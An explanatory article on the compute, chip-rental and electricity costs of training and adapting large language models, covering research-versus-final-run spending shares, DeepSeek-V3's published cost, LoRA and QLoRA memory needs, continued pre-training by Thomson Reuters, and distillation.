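Much of the early work consists of small trials. To choose between two designs or two mixtures of text, a team trains a small model with each and compares their predictions. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 84 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation, so a hundred such trials take less than 10,000 GPU-hours.

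Some improvements disappear in larger models, so the team repeats promising trials at larger sizes. A trial with 1% of GPT-4's training compute takes about 147,000 GPU-hours. Fifty such trials would take half as much chip time as the final run.

Generating training text with a model adds to the total. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 4.9 × 10^23 operations to write 5 trillion tokens. That is 5% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, but the team may discard much of the text and so need to generate more.

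Developers also train large models that they release late or never. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still in training, and then delayed its release. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, about as many as GPT-4 had according to the leak.

Companies rarely say how much of their computing goes to this work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) checked whether other companies followed the same pattern. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on research compute in the documents for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong.

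The documents don't give the cost of each final run, so Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute into GPU-hours and multiplied by a rental price. They did not know the utilisation or the price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for both, with most prices between $1.50 and $3 per GPU-hour. They compared each year's spending with the models released in the 12-month period that began three months after the start of that year, because companies pay for research before they release the results.

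| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The error bars are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the company's total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers rented computing but not research on its own machines. The article's appendix also puts utilisation in reinforcement learning at 1–10%, a lower range than in the main text, which makes final runs look more expensive.

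All three shares measure spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between trials, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. Even so, final runs would make up half the spending only if the estimates were too low by a factor of two for MiniMax and five for OpenAI.

### What a first-time developer needs

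The 6,800 H100s in the GPT-4-scale example use about 14.7 million GPU-hours in 90 days. If a chip-hour costs the same for research as for the final run, the shares in the table convert directly into chip-hours. Suppose a new developer allows nine months for research before the final run:

| Final run's share | Total H100-hours | H100s needed during the nine months | Research time on 6,800 H100s |
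|---|---|---|---|
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | 65 million | 7,700 | 10 months |
| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | 120 million | 15,900 | 21 months |
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | 154 million | 21,000 | 28 months |

On these figures, the research needs more chips than the final run and needs them for three times as long. However, the research chips do not all have to be in one place. Many trials fit on a few servers, so a developer can run them on older or scattered chips that would be useless for the final run.

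The table probably overstates what someone would need to build a single model. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each released several models in the period, and some of their research was for later ones. But these companies already had working software and experienced staff, while a new team has to pay for its own mistakes.

A common reply is that followers can skip much of the exploration. They can read papers, hire people from leading laboratories, train on the output of stronger models, or learn from a rival's success that an approach works. If this saves a lot of research, followers should use a larger share of their compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits this prediction, though much less well without its video models. Anthropic said that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai does not fit the prediction. Denain and Wu consider three companies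 too few to settle the question.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two reasons to be more sceptical. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Large laboratories also copy ideas from others, by reading the academic literature and hiring researchers from universities and smaller companies.

But the share that goes to final runs is an imperfect measure of how much followers save. If a follower does less research and also trains a smaller final model, both amounts fall and the share can stay the same. MiniMax and Z.ai spent 23 to 35 times less on research compute than OpenAI, in a slightly later period, and still released useful models. Followers can clearly get by with much less, but neither company came close to eliminating experiments. A newcomer who budgets only for the final run is therefore likely to run out of chip time before starting it.

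### What chip time costs

Small cloud companies, often called neoclouds, charge less for an hour on an H100 than the largest cloud companies do, and customers who commit for a year usually pay less per hour than those who can leave at any time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports mid-October prices of $2.74 for completed neocloud rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised on-demand rentals. Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity that customers book and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

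The price also changes quickly, and it has been rising even though chips from 2022 would normally be getting cheaper by now. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) describes a 22% rise in a single month, to $3.28 in early September, as companies that could not get newer chips turned to H100s.

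Newer chips cost more per hour. Nvidia's B200, which is a little slower than the GB200, rented for $8.92 in early December 2026, up from $6.38 three months before, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news summary. Other reports suggest the shortage was easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for the same generation from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. These reports are consistent if prices rose over the autumn and began to fall at the end of it. A budget based on any one week's price could easily be wrong by a third.

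An H100 card costs $25,000 to $35,000, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* lists a complete server with eight of them at $400,000 or more, which is at least $50,000 per chip. The investment newsletter *Temple 8* puts a B200 at about $40,000 without the server. Spheron and Fluence both sell computing, so their prices are best read as a rough guide.

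A cluster also needs a network, a building, cooling and a power supply. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. A GB200 and its overheads need roughly 2 kilowatts, so each chip's share is about $100,000. Huang was probably thinking of Nvidia's latest systems, so this figure may be too high for GB200s.

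### Renting a run and building a cluster

With these prices, the two standard runs cost:

| | GPT-4-scale | Frontier-scale (5 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours at 40% utilisation | 14.7 million | 351 million |
| Renting H100s at $2.74 | $40 million | $960 million |
| Renting H100s at $5.97 | $88 million | $2.1 billion |
| Renting GB200s at the B200 price of $8.92 | $52 million | $1.2 billion |
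| Building a GB200 cluster for a 90-day run | $270 million (2,700 chips) | $6.4 billion (64,000 chips) |

Building a cluster costs about five times as much as renting the same chips for a 90-day run, mainly because the owner still has the cluster afterward. If the cluster lasts five years, the run uses a twentieth of its life, or $320 million of its $6.4 billion cost. For each day of use, a customer who rents at $8.92 therefore pays nearly four times what the equipment costs its owner.

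Some of that difference pays for electricity, staff, interest and the owner's profit. Much of it pays for the right to leave after three months. Cape Fear Advisors compared contracts of different lengths and found that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, charged about $40 million per megawatt per year for commitments of three to six months. Five-year contracts with other companies cost between $9.7 million and $18.7 million per megawatt per year. A five-year customer for the 64,000-chip cluster, which needs about 128 megawatts, would pay far less per hour but owe $6 billion to $12 billion in total, which is roughly the cost of building the cluster or more.

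Short contracts are very profitable for chip owners while rents stay high. 中财网 estimates that cloud companies recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months. But rents could fall before owners recover that cost, and SpaceX's price cut shows how quickly a fall can start.

A buyer also can't count on renting 64,000 networked chips at the hourly price. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity for every GPU type was sold out in early 2026, and a single order of this size could raise the market price. The rental figure for a GPT-4-scale run is more realistic, since 2,700 GB200s fit in 38 racks.

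Research multiplies the cost by the same factor as the chip-hours. At $2.74 an hour, renting H100s for the full programme behind a GPT-4-scale model costs $180 million to $420 million, compared with $40 million for the final run. With the same split between research and the final run, the full programme for a frontier-scale model on GB200s costs $5.5 billion to $13 billion. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, though that also has to cover the chips that serve its users.

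### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In January 2025, confusion between the cost of a final run and the cost of a whole programme became front-page news. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had put the training cost at $5.576 million, and many people took this as the price of building a model that could compete with OpenAI's. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, the extension to longer passages 119,000, and post-training 5,000. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. The report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. At $50,000 per chip, including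 servers, the cluster's 2,048 H800s would have cost about $100 million, or 18 times the published figure.

SemiAnalysis, one of the best-known critics, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on GPUs, and put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came later, when training a model of the same quality should have been cheaper anyway.

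Defenders such as Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, pointed out that DeepSeek had disclosed the exclusions in its report and that the chip-hours were plausible. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so finishing it in 2.664 million chip-hours meant running the H800s at an average of 35% of their 16-bit peak. That rate is ordinary, especially for a run largely in 8-bit.

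The $5.6 million is therefore believable as the rental value of the final run but very misleading as the cost of developing V3. SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion isn't the cost of developing V3 either, because DeepSeek could use its servers for years, for many models and for its users. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the final run and V3's share of the research would together cost between $25 million and $58 million at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek has not published the real amount. It later said that training R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, cost $294,000, but this covers only the training added to V3.

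### Staff and data

Computing is the largest expense for AI companies. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reports Epoch AI estimates that research and inference computing together made up 57–70% of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion that year, $6.8 billion of it on computing. Epoch AI could not separate staff from other costs in the remaining $2.9 billion. The Anthropic figures come partly from projections the company made near the end of the year.

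Staff account for a larger share of the cost of a small project. Fifty engineers at $400,000 a year would cost $20 million a year, half the rent for a GPT-4-scale run. Public collections such as FineWeb provide a lot of text for free, but developers also pay for licences, for experts to write and check examples, and sometimes for legal settlements. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

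### Electricity and building time

At full load, an H100 and its share of the servers, network and cooling draw 1.4 to 1.7 kilowatts, depending on which of Epoch AI's overhead figures is used. A rack of 72 GB200s draws about 120 kilowatts. Adding 20% for cooling and power conversion gives 2 kilowatts per chip, slightly more than the 1.8 kilowatts per chip available in Meta's five-building cluster.

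| Cluster | Power at full load |
|---|---|
| 6,800 H100s (GPT-4-scale in 90 days) | 9–12 megawatts |
| 64,000 GB200s (frontier-scale in 90 days) | 128 megawatts |
| 100,000 H100s | 140–170 megawatts |
| 100,000 GB200s | 200 megawatts |

An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 GB200s draw about as much power as 165,000 homes. The electricity costs much less than renting the chips. Running 64,000 GB200s at full load for 90 days takes about 280 gigawatt-hours, which costs $22 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 2% of the $1.2 billion rent.

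Getting the electricity to the site is much harder than paying for it. Fluence says it can deliver H100s in two to three weeks, but few places have 200 megawatts to spare, and a new grid connection can take years. xAI got its first 100,000 H100s running in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, which is still the usual example of a fast build. It started with an empty appliance factory and brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time.

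Building on an empty site takes longer. At OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, the data-centre company Crusoe began work on two buildings in June 2024 and had them running by September 2025. Together they have just over 200 megawatts of power and room for about 100,000 GB200s. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that much larger sites take between one and four years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. A developer with the money for a frontier-scale cluster but no site can therefore expect to wait at least a year before training, unless it can rent one that is already built.

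## What a handful of accelerators can do

One server with eight H100s can run some of the largest open-weight models and adapt many smaller ones, so a buyer who only wants to run or adapt a finished model doesn't need a 200-megawatt site. The server costs about $400,000 and draws as much electricity as ten American homes. It would need centuries to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

### Fitting a model into memory

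The 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, so holding them takes two H100s. The 4-bit weights take up 35 GB and fit on one H100 or a 48 GB workstation card.

A conversation needs working memory too. Recalculating everything about the earlier tokens for each new one would be very slow, so the software stores two lists of numbers per layer for each token, known as the key-value cache. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, and each list contains 1,024 numbers, so at 16 bits one token takes

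80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB.

A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 2.6 GB of memory. One of 131,072 tokens, the longest the later Llama 3 models accept, takes 43 GB, more than the 4-bit weights do.

Much larger models also fit on one or two servers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has a trillion parameters. GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open Source LLMs* notes that its weights come in 4-bit form. The weights take up at least 500 GB, so they fit on eight H100s but leave less than 140 GB of memory for everything else.

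*Kimi K3*, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is too big for that server. SemiAnalysis lists its format as MXFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. The weights therefore take up about 1.5 TB, more than two servers of eight H100s can hold. AMD describes running the model on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 GiB each, or about 2.5 TB together.

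| Model | Weights | A machine that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 16-bit | 140 GB | Two H100s |
| 70 billion parameters, 4-bit | 35 GB | One H100 |
| Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | 500 GB or more | One server of eight H100s |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | About 1.5 TB | One server of eight MI355Xs, or two of eight H200s |

### Speed and the number of users

The time per token depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory. With one user and an 8,000-token conversation, an H100 running the 4-bit 70-billion-parameter model reads 37.6 GB for each new token. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes 11 milliseconds, so the model can produce at most 89 tokens a second.

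The weights leave 45 GB free, enough for 17 such conversations. If the chip handles all 17 together, each step reads the weights once, plus all 17 caches. A step then takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets 42 tokens a second. That is half the speed of a single conversation running alone, but the chip produces eight times as many tokens in total. Real software is slower because it never uses the full memory speed.

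If each employee of a company is waiting for an answer 5% of the time, one H100 that handles 17 conversations at once can serve about 340 employees on average, though fewer at busy times.

Long prompts cause a different delay. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, so the limit is how fast the chip can do arithmetic. An 8,000-token prompt takes 2 × 70 billion × 8,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 operations, or about three seconds on one H100 at 40% utilisation, before the first word of the answer appears.

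When a mixture-of-experts model serves a single user, the chips read only its active parameters for each token. Kimi K3's active parameters take up about 55 GB, which eight MI355Xs could read in under a millisecond at their combined 64 TB per second. The chips also have to exchange results at each of the model's 93 layers. If each layer needs two exchanges of 20 microseconds, the exchanges add 3.7 milliseconds per token, about four times as long as the reading takes.

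Serving more users at once helps such a model less at first, because their tokens go to different experts. K3's router sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. If the choices were random, 64 simultaneous users would need about two thirds of the experts in every layer, and the chips would have to read most of the model at each step. Moonshot also replaced ordinary attention in 69 of K3's layers with a type that, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, reduces memory use and computation for long inputs.

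### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, so it needs 16 bytes for each, as pre-training does. For 70 billion parameters that is 1.12 TB, which fills the memory of 14 H100s before counting intermediate results. Some set-ups leave out the 32-bit master copy of the weights and need only 12 bytes per parameter.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by leaving the original weights unchanged. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, for example, contains 67 million numbers. LoRA freezes it and adds two smaller matrices, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192. Their product has the same shape as the original matrix, but the two contain only 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The developer chooses the adapter's rank, which is 16 in this example.

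One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so at first the model behaves as before. During training, each input goes through both the frozen matrix and the adapter, and the software adds the results. The backward pass still runs through the whole model, but only the adapter's numbers change, so only they need gradients and optimiser state. Afterwards the developer can add the adapter to the original weights, so the model runs as fast as before.

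Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA* and tested it on GPT-3, where it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The adapter took up 35 MB. Storing a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take 354 GB with LoRA, compared with 35 TB for a hundred complete copies.

LoRA also reduces the computation needed for training. Ordinary training takes six operations per parameter per token, two of which calculate how each weight should change. LoRA skips those two for the frozen weights, so each token takes slightly more than four operations per parameter. In the GPT-3 test, speed rose by a third, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens a second per chip, less than the 50% gain expected from the operation count alone.

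The frozen weights of a 70-billion-parameter model still take up 140 GB. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrinks each one to 4 bits. The software divides the weights into blocks of 64, rescales each block, and rounds each weight to one of 16 values, which lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. The scaling factors also take up space, so the software compresses them to 8 bits, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model. The chip converts each matrix back to 16 bits when a calculation needs it, then discards the 16-bit copy. The adapter stays in 16 bits. If the chip is about to run out of memory, the software temporarily moves optimiser state to the computer's main memory.

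With these changes, fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model took less than 48 GB instead of more than 780 GB. For 70 billion parameters and an adapter 0.5% as large as the model, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Frozen weights | Numbers in training | Total before intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | 1,120 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA | 140 GB | 6 GB | 146 GB |
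| QLoRA | 36 GB | 6 GB | 42 GB |

Smaller models need even less hardware. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review that calls LoRA the standard way to fine-tune large models, says individuals can adapt a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning only when there isn't too much to learn. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested it on Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized collections of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning if every layer had an adapter. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which worked less well. With more data, small adapters ran out of capacity and learning slowed. LoRA also did worse in some tests when each training step covered a lot of text.

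Neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so an adapter with 350 million parameters could hold about 700 million bits. A typical token carries about 1 bit that a language model could not have predicted. By this rough estimate, the adapter has more than enough capacity for 100 million tokens of company documents, but about 20,000 times too little for the 15 trillion tokens of a typical pre-training run.

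LoRA and full fine-tuning may produce different models even when their scores match. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways. A developer who tests only the fine-tuning task could miss differences on other tasks.

### Thirty hours or 1,700 years

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own records, about as much text as 750 books. The usual rule gives

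6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

At 40% utilisation, that is 30 hours of arithmetic for one H100, or about $80 at the October rental price. One H100 doesn't have enough memory for full fine-tuning, so the hospital would either rent 16 of them for about two hours or use QLoRA on one. QLoRA needs about two thirds of the operations but spends extra time converting weights.

The table compares this job with training models from scratch.

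| Job | FLOP | One H100 | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 30 hours | 4 hours |
| Pre-train 8 billion parameters at 20 tokens each | 7.7 × 10^21 | 7 months | 4 weeks |
| Repeat GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 25 years | 3 years |
| Repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | 3.3 × 10^24 | 260 years | 33 years |
| GPT-4-scale run | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1,700 years | 210 years |
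| Frontier-scale run | 5 × 10^26 | 40,000 years | 5,000 years |

An eight-chip server can therefore pre-train a small model in a month, which is useful for research and teaching. The result would be much weaker than models that anyone can download. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which is the same size, on 36 trillion tokens. That is 225 times as much text as the server's model would be trained on.

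Fine-tuning takes little compute even for the largest open-weight models. With LoRA, 100 million tokens on Kimi K3 take about 4 × 104 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19 operations, the same as full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model. The 4-bit weights and an adapter of 0.5% would take up about 1.7 TB, which fits in an eight-chip MI355X server. Full fine-tuning of K3 would need 45 TB of memory, or 560 H100s.

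### Removing the memory limit

With suitable software, a single GPU can train a model of more than 100 billion parameters. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this by keeping the parameters, gradients and optimiser state in the computer's main memory, which costs roughly a quarter to a half as much per gigabyte as accelerator memory.

The GPU holds only the layer it is working on and the next one. While it calculates one layer, the software copies in the next layer's weights and sends finished gradients back. The GPU saves intermediate results only every few layers and recalculates the rest during the backward pass. The CPU, rather than the GPU, updates the weights, because moving all the optimiser state to the GPU and back would take more time than the GPU's faster arithmetic would save. Copying a layer takes the same time however much text the GPU processes with it, so large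 batches keep the GPU busy. Without the overlap between copying and calculating, training speed fell by 31%.

One H200 in a machine with 1.5 TB of main memory trained a model with 120 billion parameters. The parameters need 12 bytes each, or 1.44 TB in total, which nearly filled that memory. On a GH200, the system reached 284 trillion FLOP/s for a 7-billion-parameter model and more than 250 trillion for a 32-billion-parameter one.

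That speed, 250 trillion FLOP/s, is a respectable quarter or so of the chip's peak. The hospital's fine-tuning job would take 47 hours at that rate, but pre-training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, as the Apertus team did, would take 800 years. A GPT-4-scale run would take about 2,700 years.

On an RTX 3090, a cheaper gaming card with 24 GB of memory, MegaTrain processed 341 tokens a second with a 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take three and a half days, and pre-training on 20 tokens per parameter would take 26 years.

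Yuan and colleagues tested training quality only on fine-tuning. After training on 276,500 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on similar problems rose from 33% to 89%, the same as with ordinary software. The match shows that MegaTrain trains correctly, but the model probably learned less than the increase suggests, because many of the problems are reworded versions of one another and a random split can put one version in the training set and another in the test set.

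The paper suggests that adding solid-state drives could bring "trillion-parameter training within reach of everyday systems". That may come true for fine-tuning. At 250 trillion FLOP/s, training a dense trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take four weeks, if the drives could keep up. Pre-training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 15,000 years.

### Continued pre-training

A developer can also continue pre-training an open-weight model on hundreds of billions of tokens, a middle option between a weekend of fine-tuning and a full training run. The best-documented recent example comes from Thomson Reuters, the legal-information and news company. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that the company built on Alibaba's Qwen models with a team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists. The larger one started from Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397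 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active.

The team first changed how the model answers politically sensitive questions. It then continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens, selected from more than 19 trillion. About a third were the company's own documents, a third were machine-written text based on those documents, and a third were general material to stop the model from forgetting other skills. The team then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers and finished with two rounds of reinforcement learning.

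Continued pre-training damaged the skills Alibaba had added in post-training. The team tried to prevent this with LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs, but these also made the model learn less about law. None of the resulting models was better than one that had skipped continued pre-training. The team succeeded by training aggressively and then averaging the new weights with the old ones, giving the new weights a fairly small share of the average.

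The final run used 87,842 B200-hours over three weeks, more than half of them for reinforcement learning. The team never had more than 368 B200s. A single eight-chip server would need 15 months to supply the same hours, and it could not hold the 6.4 TB of memory needed to fully train the model at 16 bytes per parameter. This kind of adaptation therefore takes dozens or hundreds of chips, compared with thousands for a GPT-4-scale run in 90 days.

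Chen and colleagues put the larger model's training compute at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2% of GPT-4's. This is almost certainly too high. They assume 85% utilisation in continued pre-training and get 2.5 × 10^23 for that stage. By the usual rule, 17 billion active parameters and 200 billion tokens take only

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) ≈ 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP,

a twelfth as much. In terms of MFU, the chips reached about 7%. The 85% may be the share of time the chips were busy, which says little about how much useful arithmetic they did. The chip-hours are the more reliable figure.

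The company estimates that the final run cost less than $450,000, or about $5 per chip-hour. It would have cost $780,000 at the B200 price of early December. The whole project, including staff, legal experts, outside suppliers and earlier research, cost about $40 million. The final run was about 1% of that total, although the company expects to reuse much of what the rest paid for.

Here is how the larger model compares with Qwen3.5-397B:

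| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| ContractScrub (contract review) | 40.9 | 56.3 |
| US bar exam, multiple choice | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| LEXam (law-school exams) | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |

On the same average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5. But Thomson Reuters chose the tests, wrote 20 of them and weighted the set heavily towards law. The public legal benchmarks are better evidence of improvement. The model gained on six of the seven that Chen and colleagues single out, and the average rose from 63.2 to 69.6.

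### Distillation and small-scale reinforcement learning

A developer can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Generating the examples with the larger model (the teacher) takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token, and training the smaller model (the student) on them takes the usual 6.

Wani and colleagues estimate that distilling DeepSeek-R1 into an 8-billion-parameter model takes 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 622 H100-hours, using 800,000 examples that they estimate contain about 600 million tokens. By their account, this is less than 1/2,000 of the compute needed to train the smaller model without distillation.

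Both figures need correcting because the calculation counts all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Counting only those gives a total of 7.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 54 H100-hours at the same utilisation. The real number of H100-hours would be higher, because utilisation is low when chips generate text, and long reasoning examples may well average more than the assumed 750 tokens.

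The 2,000-fold saving is also misleading, because the student was already a finished model, Qwen3-8B, whose pre-training took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Distillation added less than 0.1% to that compute and can't replace pre-training.

The gains are still large. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 30.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 10% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 49% on GPQA and 50.4% on the AIME. It also beat Meta's ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 46.7% and 22.5%.

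A handful of accelerators is also enough for small-scale reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If an attempt averages 1,000 tokens, generating the attempts and training a LoRA adapter on all of them takes about 1.5 × 10^19 operations. One H100 at 10% utilisation would take 43 hours to do this.

LoRA matched full fine-tuning in these tests even at rank 1. On a larger set of problems, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model began to check its own work and backtrack when an approach failed.

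### Does adaptation add anything new?

Many researchers suspect that adaptation only brings out what the base model can already do. Wani and colleagues, for example, say that fine-tuning can change a model's style but cannot give it new knowledge.

Reinforcement learning fits the claim best. In the method Thinking Machines used, each attempt gives the model roughly one bit of information, which is whether the attempt succeeded. The 320,000 attempts in the mathematics experiment therefore provided at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. That is far too little to contain much mathematics, but enough to make the model use good methods more often. A model that never succeeds learns nothing. However, small changes can accumulate over many rounds, because each one affects what the model tries next, so the bit count does not rule out reinforcement learning producing new skills.

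Results from ordinary fine-tuning support this. Dettmers and colleagues found that 9,000 well-chosen conversations made a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a larger collection. If the model were mainly learning facts, the 450,000 examples should have worked better.

Distillation is harder to classify. The student is trained on every step of the teacher's reasoning, so 600 million tokens could teach it over a thousand times as much as the reinforcement-learning experiment. Llama's AIME score may have risen from 10% to 50% because it learned new mathematics, or because it already knew enough but had never learned to work through a problem at length. The scores alone don't show which.

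Continued pre-training gives the strongest evidence against the claim. Chen and colleagues compared models with and without it, giving both the same amount of post-training. The best models with continued pre-training did better in law and general skills. Alibaba presumably did not have the company's private documents, so some of the improvement probably came from new knowledge. However, the general material in the mix could explain part of it, and the score on law-school exams did not rise. Several of the larger gains were in handling long documents, reviewing contracts and carrying out legal tasks, which the base model may have partly known how to do.

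The claim seems roughly right for small fine-tuning jobs and reinforcement learning, but too strong for continued pre-training on hundreds of billions of tokens. Even with that much training, the base model matters a great deal. The Thomson model was weak at coding because its base model, Qwen, was, and it fell a little further behind. Thomson scored 39.9 on the coding tests, compared with 66.8 for Kimi K3.

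### Relying on someone else's model

Anyone who adapts a model depends on the company that released it. They can't choose the original training data, usually can't inspect it, and can't easily change the architecture. They are also bound by the model's licence, which isn't always a standard open-source one. Moonshot, for example, released K3 under its own terms.

Developers can change some inherited traits with little compute. Before continued pre-training, Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London used about 210 B200-hours to change how Qwen3.5-397B answers questions on which governments disagree. Its score on a test of such questions rose by roughly 75 points on a 100-point scale, while its general abilities hardly changed. But this approach only corrects problems the developer knows to look for, and Chen and colleagues cite early research suggesting that some properties from pre-training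 may survive later changes.

They argue that the dependence fades because a company can build each new version on its own previous adapted model, so after a few rounds the original matters little. This is plausible for legal knowledge and writing style but less convincing for general ability, because competitors will keep releasing models with far more pre-training. To gain those improvements, the company would have to switch to a new base and repeat the adaptation.

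For now, the open-weight models available to build on are good. In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and first among open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), used the same company's scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

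Adaptation also takes time. Chen and colleagues needed three months to build on Qwen3.5-397B, which they describe as roughly equal to the best models of November 2025. In their own tests, the result caught up with several models from the first half of 2026, mainly in legal work. A buyer without a large collection of specialist data would probably gain less.

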